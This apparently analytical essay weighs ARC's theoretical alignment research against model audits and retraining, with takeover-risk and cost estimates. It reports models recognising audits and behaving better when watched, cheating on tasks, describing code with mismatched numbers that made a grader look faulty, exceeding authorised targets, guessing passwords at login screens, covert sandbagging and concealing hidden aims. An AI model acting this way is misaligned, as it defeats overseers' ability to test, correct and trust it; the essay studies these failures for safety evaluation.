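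The next release had a broader audit, with roughly 2,000 scenarios according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the company had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, and that Opus 5.5 got the best scores of any model so far. Outsiders scrutinised the model's alignment less than its ability. METR (2026), an independent testing organisation, examined how much Opus 5.5 might speed up AI research, but stated that it had not tried to assess the model's alignment.

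OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before the company uses it internally. After the Hugging Face incident, it also built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. A few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

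These audits seem most informative about misbehaviour that is common across many situations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a similar distinction. It concludes, partly from its alignment assessment, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It argues that misalignment that appears only in certain contexts has low expected harm, but lists among its limitations that such cases may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. A model that waits for 2032 is one of these context-dependent cases.

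### Models that recognise tests

A model that detects an audit might behave better during it than afterwards. In 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often described the scenarios as tests. The company said it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Newer models often recognise tests and don't always mention it, so Anthropic looks for this recognition in a model's internal activity. An investigator uses interpretability tools on each audit transcript, and a judge decides whether the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares the published shares of transcripts that met both conditions: 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos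 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, which was released in November.

Plain questioning could not have produced those figures, so internal tools have a clear advantage here. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the recognition changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. A model might avoid a harmful action because it suspects a test, which would make the audit score too favourable, or take the action because it assumes nothing is real, which would make the score too harsh.

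Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Astra recognised it was being tested in 41.1% of samples when it reasoned at length. Apollo used its own tests, so this figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 43%. Transformer quotes Apollo as concluding that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment. OpenAI acknowledged in the same system card that it probably couldn't catch the model if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

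Some experiments do measure the effect. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of recognition in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour rose modestly, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic had also measured a rise in misalignment in Claude Sonnet 4.5 under similar treatment.

A small outside test in November found a larger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days and used one task.

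Suppose a model cheats 34% of the time when it thinks a task is real and 7% when it recognises a test. If it recognises 43% of an audit's scenarios, the audit will measure a rate of about 22%, a third below the rate on tasks it thinks are real. These figures come from different tests, so the calculation only illustrates how large the distortion could be. A model that deliberately waits for a real opportunity would never cheat in a test it recognised, so the audit's results would look better the more scenarios it recognised.

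Peralice also nearly missed some of the cheating. Fable 5.2 had described its solutions with numbers that differed from those in its code, and on a first reading the description made the grader look faulty.

Auditors can respond by making tests more realistic. Anthropic has developed a measure of how easily someone can tell audit transcripts from real use, and has tried giving the auditor real resources from deployment. An estimator would not run the model, so the model would have no test to recognise. But someone would still have to describe real use accurately, which is also what makes realistic tests hard to build.

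### Comparing the promises

Audits can change release decisions now, at a cost that companies already accept. They can also find problems that nobody had thought to specify. An investigator who reads strange transcripts may notice a type of harm that ARC's estimate would leave out because its catastrophe detector doesn't detect it.

ARC aims to estimate how likely a model is to fail in ways that no test has produced. An audit gives no comparable estimate because its scenarios are not a random sample of real use. Even if they were, 2,300 sessions without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 0.13%, by the 3/n rule. A working estimator could in principle estimate a rate as low as one in a trillion, but none exists for any useful model, so a company deciding whether to release a model next month can run an audit but has no estimator to use instead.

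The two approaches could eventually complement each other. Auditors could suggest circumstances in which a model seems likely to misbehave, and an estimator could calculate how likely it is to misbehave in them.

### Audits plus retraining

Developers may not need theory to fix ordinary failures, because they can audit a model, retrain it to remove whatever they find, and audit it again. While Mythos 5.1 was in training, Anthropic's staff noticed that some tasks rewarded it for guessing passwords when it met a login screen. They checked every task of that type, found that about half encouraged cheating or left room for it, and removed those tasks from future training. Because they knew the cause, they could remove it without penalising the model for getting caught.

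That fix came too late for the finished model. When a task had a login screen but supplied no password, Mythos 5.1 still tried to guess one every time, as did every other Claude model in the comparison. A company can release a model with a known fault like this if the harm is small. If the model had a dangerous aim, the company would have to retrain it or hold it back, and Christiano worries that by then neither may be a good option.

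AI agents can already do some of the retraining. In the August experiment that Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the agents' fixes largely preserved the models' other abilities. But Anthropic notes that the experiment did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further reinforcement learning, which is how companies train their strongest models.

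How much the cycle of auditing and retraining helps depends on whether retraining removes a problem or only its symptoms. Suppose an audit finds 58 of 100 models with hidden aims. If retraining always works, 42 dangerous models remain. If it works half the time and otherwise teaches the model to pass the audit, 71 remain, and all of them pass. A second audit would help only if it could find things the first one missed.

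In AuditBench, models were harder to audit when their training explicitly penalised confessions than when it only showed them examples of not confessing. The researchers wanted the models to conceal their behaviour, whereas a developer would want to remove it. However, concealment and removal can produce the same test scores.

Audits plus retraining may well be enough for faults that show up often and have a cause someone can find. They don't yet justify confidence about rare or deliberately hidden faults, which ARC's theory is meant to address.

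### Results that would change the case for theory

The case for theory would be weaker if auditors, working blind, could reliably find aims that models had developed naturally. It would be weaker still if auditors succeeded as often with more capable models, and if models behaved the same when researchers suppressed their recognition of tests. Retrained models would also need to go through the further reinforcement learning that Chen and colleagues left out, and then pass audits by people who took no part in the retraining. Together, these results would give a funder good reason to spend the money on more auditors.

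The case would be stronger if a model passed a thorough audit and then pursued a harmful aim in real use, especially if auditors with full access could not find the cause afterwards. A growing gap between behaviour in recognised and unrecognised tests would also strengthen it. The figures from 2026 suggest such a trend, but the best evidence of a large gap comes from one task. The incidents that audits missed this year are weaker support, because most involved models overreaching to finish a task, and better monitoring might have caught them.

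Even if audits did very badly for a year, that would show only that developers need another method, not that ARC's estimators are more likely to work. A direct comparison would be more informative, and it could start with very small networks. Researchers could train a rare failure into some networks, leave others alone, and compare how well auditors and ARC's estimators tell the two groups apart with the same amount of computing.

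## Estimating the value of the work

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, and gives the example of a fall from 20% to 19.6%. In that example, ARC has a 1 in 250 chance of preventing a takeover.

The estimate starts from the roughly 10% chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Christiano adds that success would greatly reduce the risk, that working on the problem now makes success significantly more likely, and that the work could also help in smaller ways. He does not put numbers on these claims, so the split below is only an illustration.

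### From a chance of success to a fall in risk

Suppose the chance of success is 10% if ARC continues its work, and would be 6% if ARC stopped and others took up the problem later. ARC's work then adds 4 percentage points to the chance of success. If success would halve the risk of takeover, the work reduces that risk by 2%, which is 0.4 percentage points if the risk is 20%. This matches Christiano's example, though he also counts the smaller benefits, so he may expect slightly less from the main goals.

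Success might matter only if existing methods break down, and Christiano thinks there is a 20–30% chance that they will. If the chance is 25% and half of the breakdowns lead to takeover, breakdowns account for 12.5 of the 20 percentage points of risk. The last column of the table assumes that success halves only those 12.5 points.

| Chance of success | Share of total risk removed | Fall in risk | Fall in risk if success matters only where current methods fail |
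|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0.4 points | 0.25 points |
| 3% | 0.6% | 0.12 points | 0.075 points |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.04 points | 0.025 points |

Under the narrower assumption, the estimate returns to 0.4 points only if a successful ARC would prevent 80% of the takeovers that follow a breakdown. That would be difficult, because developers would have to adopt the method in the middle of a crisis. If only a fifth of breakdowns led to takeover, breakdowns would account for 5 points of risk, so even a method that prevented every such takeover would be worth only 0.2 points at a 10% chance of success.

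Timing could lower these figures further. Existing methods seem most likely to fail when AI is improving very quickly, which is also when ARC is least likely to have finished its research.

For someone pessimistic about the main goals, by-products may matter almost as much. Matolcsi thinks ARC's research could produce a useful technique along the way, much as attempts to reverse-engineer networks produced sparse autoencoders. A 20% chance of a technique that removed 0.5% of the risk would be worth 0.02 points, half as much as the main goals at a 1% chance of success. The estimate would be lower for anyone who worries that better estimators would speed up AI training.

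### Who believes which number

Matolcsi wrote in 2025 that ARC's researchers usually gave their ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of succeeding. He thought those odds would clearly make the project worth working on, but he put the chance at about 0%. He admitted that this might sound overconfident, but said that so much was at stake that he would have to work at ARC if he gave any higher number, so he had to rely on his own judgement of the plans.

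An estimate of "about 0%" is too vague to help a funder much, because it could mean a 1% chance of success or a 0.01% chance. At 1%, ARC's work would have a 1 in 2,500 chance of preventing a takeover, which might justify a grant. At 0.01%, the chance would be 1 in 250,000, which almost certainly would not.

If ARC grew to 20 people and spent $500,000 per person each year, including computing and offices, three years would cost $30 million. Each percentage point of risk removed would then cost $75 million at a 10% chance of success, $750 million at 1% and $75 billion at 0.01%. Even $750 million would be cheap for a one-point cut in the risk of permanently losing control of AI, so on paper ARC looks like a bargain at almost any chance of success that people give. A funder learns more by asking what other safety projects would do with the same $30 million. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in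 Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, another AI safety research organisation, received commitments of roughly that amount in 2025.

### How far to trust a founder

People who think a project is hopeless rarely work on it, and Matolcsi left ARC because he had become so sceptical of its agenda. The remaining staff's opinions are therefore bound to be more favourable, on average, than those of everyone who has looked closely at the agenda. Christiano's announcement is also a recruitment notice, which could bias it in ARC's favour, but in it he gives ARC a 90% chance of missing its most ambitious goals, and in the comments he volunteers one of the main arguments against working there.

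Christiano also knows the agenda better than its critics do. Matolcsi spent 15 months at ARC and says he never fully understood how Christiano and Mark Xu thought about it. This makes his near-zero estimate less reliable, but it also makes the 10% harder to trust. If a full-time colleague could not follow the reasoning well enough to restate it, a funder is unlikely to be able to check it.

If we read his odds on ARC's two bets as 90% that explanations exist and 40% that finding them is feasible, there is a 36% chance that both are true. The 10% overall chance then requires ARC to have about a 28% chance of finding a working method in time and extending it to real-world data. That looks high for a handful of researchers who cannot yet explain a network with 432 parameters. If it were 10% instead, the overall chance would be 3.6%, close to the middle row of the table.

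A funder who can't choose between Christiano's and Matolcsi's estimates could average them. Giving the two equal weight puts the chance of success at about 5%, so including Matolcsi, a completely sceptical insider, only halves Christiano's estimate.

### What shorter forecasts change

Christiano's 10% is ARC's chance of succeeding before a deadline, so it should fall when the deadline moves closer. If he assumed a one in ten chance of superintelligence within a year when he made that estimate, and ARC cannot succeed in under a year, then ARC's chance in the longer scenarios would be about 11%. Raising the chance of superintelligence within a year to the one in three he gave Patel would lower ARC's overall chance from 10% to about 7.4%, and the expected reduction in risk from 0.4 to 0.3 percentage points.

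Faster AI could also help ARC. In September, Christiano noted OpenAI's prediction that it might be possible to fully automate AI research within 18 months. Systems that came close to this could do much of ARC's mathematics. If they raised ARC's chance of success in the longer scenarios from 11% to 15%, the overall estimate would return to 10%. Forecasters still disagree about AI timelines, and someone who shares the longer forecast that Ege Erdil defended on Patel's podcast has little reason to lower their estimate for ARC.

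Forecasts that superintelligence will arrive soon probably matter more for comparing ARC's theory with other work. If superintelligence may be a year away, better monitoring and security could reduce the risk whether it arrives soon or later, while ARC's theory would help only if it arrives later.

### People and money

Very few people do this kind of research. In its 2025 survey of technical AI safety, Arb Research estimated that between 1 and 10 people worked full-time in ARC's field, which the survey lists as *Heuristic explanations*. It estimated that more than 500 worked full-time on improving models by adjusting their outputs, mostly in AI companies' training teams. These estimates are rough, since the surveyors spent only about two hours on each entry, but the difference is too large to be due to that.

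In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center listed five full-time researchers, four research collaborators and three people in operations. Some researchers have since left, but Christiano has returned and Winer is now full-time, so the number of researchers is about the same. Christiano is hiring a chief of staff to take over nearly everything except the research direction, and plans to hire more researchers within a few months.

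The public figures on ARC's finances are old or hard to interpret. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center* records a two-year grant of $1.25 million in November 2022 from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving. Kindora's *Alignment Research Center* lists about $4.55 million for 2025, but ARC paid that sum to METR, its former evaluations team. The payment is labelled as a spin-off, so it doesn't show what ARC spends on theory.

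No funder appears to have published an assessment of ARC's agenda in 2025 or 2026. Open Philanthropy's note on the 2022 grant describes ARC's work but does not estimate the chance that it will succeed. Grant-makers may have assessed the agenda privately, but an outsider who wants a second opinion on Christiano's 10% estimate has only Matolcsi's posts and scattered comments from other researchers.

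### One more researcher, or one more dollar

A single donor or new researcher at ARC would account for only part of the 0.4-point reduction in takeover risk. In the illustrative split, ARC's present work raises the chance of success from 6% to 10%. If ten researchers produced that four-point increase, they added an average of 0.4 points of success each. An eleventh would probably add less, because ARC already has the best people and is pursuing the most promising ideas. If the eleventh added half the average, or 0.2 points of success, the risk of takeover would fall by 0.02 points, which is a 1 in 5,000 chance of preventing one.

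The value of an additional researcher depends heavily on what they work on. Winer, writing for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), calls the search for new estimators "extremely parallelizable". One academic could extend the method to transformers while another worked on Turing machines, an abstract model of computing, and ARC would learn something from each. But estimators are already the most advanced part of the plan. Work on real-world data currently requires too much background to hand to outsiders, and very few people understand both ARC's methods and the wider field well enough to work out what a model should be aligned to. A researcher who made progress on finding learned structure could be worth several who extended the estimators.

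New researchers also take time to hire and train. The Alignment Research Center usually starts researchers with a visit of about ten weeks to see whether both sides fit. It also takes on fellows through MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers. According to MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, each fellow meets a mentor for at least an hour a week, and often for two or three, and should be open to joining full-time by September 2027. If superintelligence arrives within a year, some of these hires will come too late.

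A donation to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) helps only if it pays for something ARC would otherwise go without. In 2022 ARC offered salaries of $150,000 to $400,000, so the Open Philanthropy grant would have paid for one to four researchers a year. If ARC now has enough money and too few suitable applicants, another million dollars might mostly replace what a different donor would have given. A prospective donor could ask ARC which hire, or how much computing, depends on the grant.

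### What the same people would do otherwise

Christiano has made a substantial sacrifice himself. He still advises governments and AI developers, including one day a week for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but less than he could.

In the earlier example, breakdowns accounted for 12.5 of the 20 points of risk, and the other 7.5 came from cases where companies use adequate methods badly. An engineer would have to remove about 0.3% of those 7.5 points to match ARC's eleventh researcher. That seems like a lot for one person among hundreds, but perhaps not for someone who could run monitoring at a leading company.

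Many of ARC's recruits could not easily take a job in urgent safety work. The group looks for people with strong backgrounds in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, and does not require experience with machine learning. Winer came from statistical physics and Lecomte from computational complexity. If such people would otherwise have stayed in their old fields, hiring them takes almost nothing away from urgent safety work. Hiring Hilton, who worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, takes more away from it.

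Christiano thinks the large majority of alignment work should go into scientific understanding rather than work like his own, with only "a bit of effort" for the most promising new methods. That could still mean a much larger ARC. Five per cent of the 500 people in Arb's estimate would be 25, about five times ARC's current research staff.

### A portfolio of gambles

Christiano calls the project a gamble, but argues that if every safety project with similar resources were as promising, some would succeed and the risk would be much lower. If 20 independent projects each had a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 88%.

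Real projects are not independent, because they all have the same deadline. If there is a one in three chance that the deadline comes too early for any of them to succeed, each project needs a 15% chance of success in the remaining cases to average 10% overall, and the chance that at least one of the 20 succeeds falls to 64%. That would still be a good portfolio. So it can make sense to fund a project that will probably fail, though this is more useful to a large funder than reassuring to a person deciding what to do with their career. The argument assumes that ARC is as promising as the other projects, so it does not show that ARC belongs in the portfolio.

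### Finding out early

Christiano thinks ARC could well recognise failure within 6–12 months. If he is right, the project's expected cost is lower because it could stop early. For example, if a four-year project has a 90% chance of failure and half of the failures become obvious by the end of the first year, stopping in those cases reduces its expected length from 4 years to 2.65. This cuts the expected cost by about a third without changing the chance of success.

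A project that survived the first year would also have a better chance of success, about 18% instead of 10%, or about 2% instead of 1% for someone who started out pessimistic. If the project failed, its researchers would be free for urgent work a year from now, when that work may matter even more. Christiano has made a similarly limited commitment, saying only that ARC will be his main focus for six months.

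These savings depend on people recognising failure. ARC has revised its plan several times, each time answering some objections and postponing others, so a bad year could easily look like a reason for another revision. Christiano does not specify in his announcement which result would make him stop. Before paying, a funder could agree with ARC on a goal that, if missed, would end the work. For example, ARC might have a year to find a method that estimates the accuracy of the 432-parameter network as efficiently as sampling does and also works on networks trained for other tasks.
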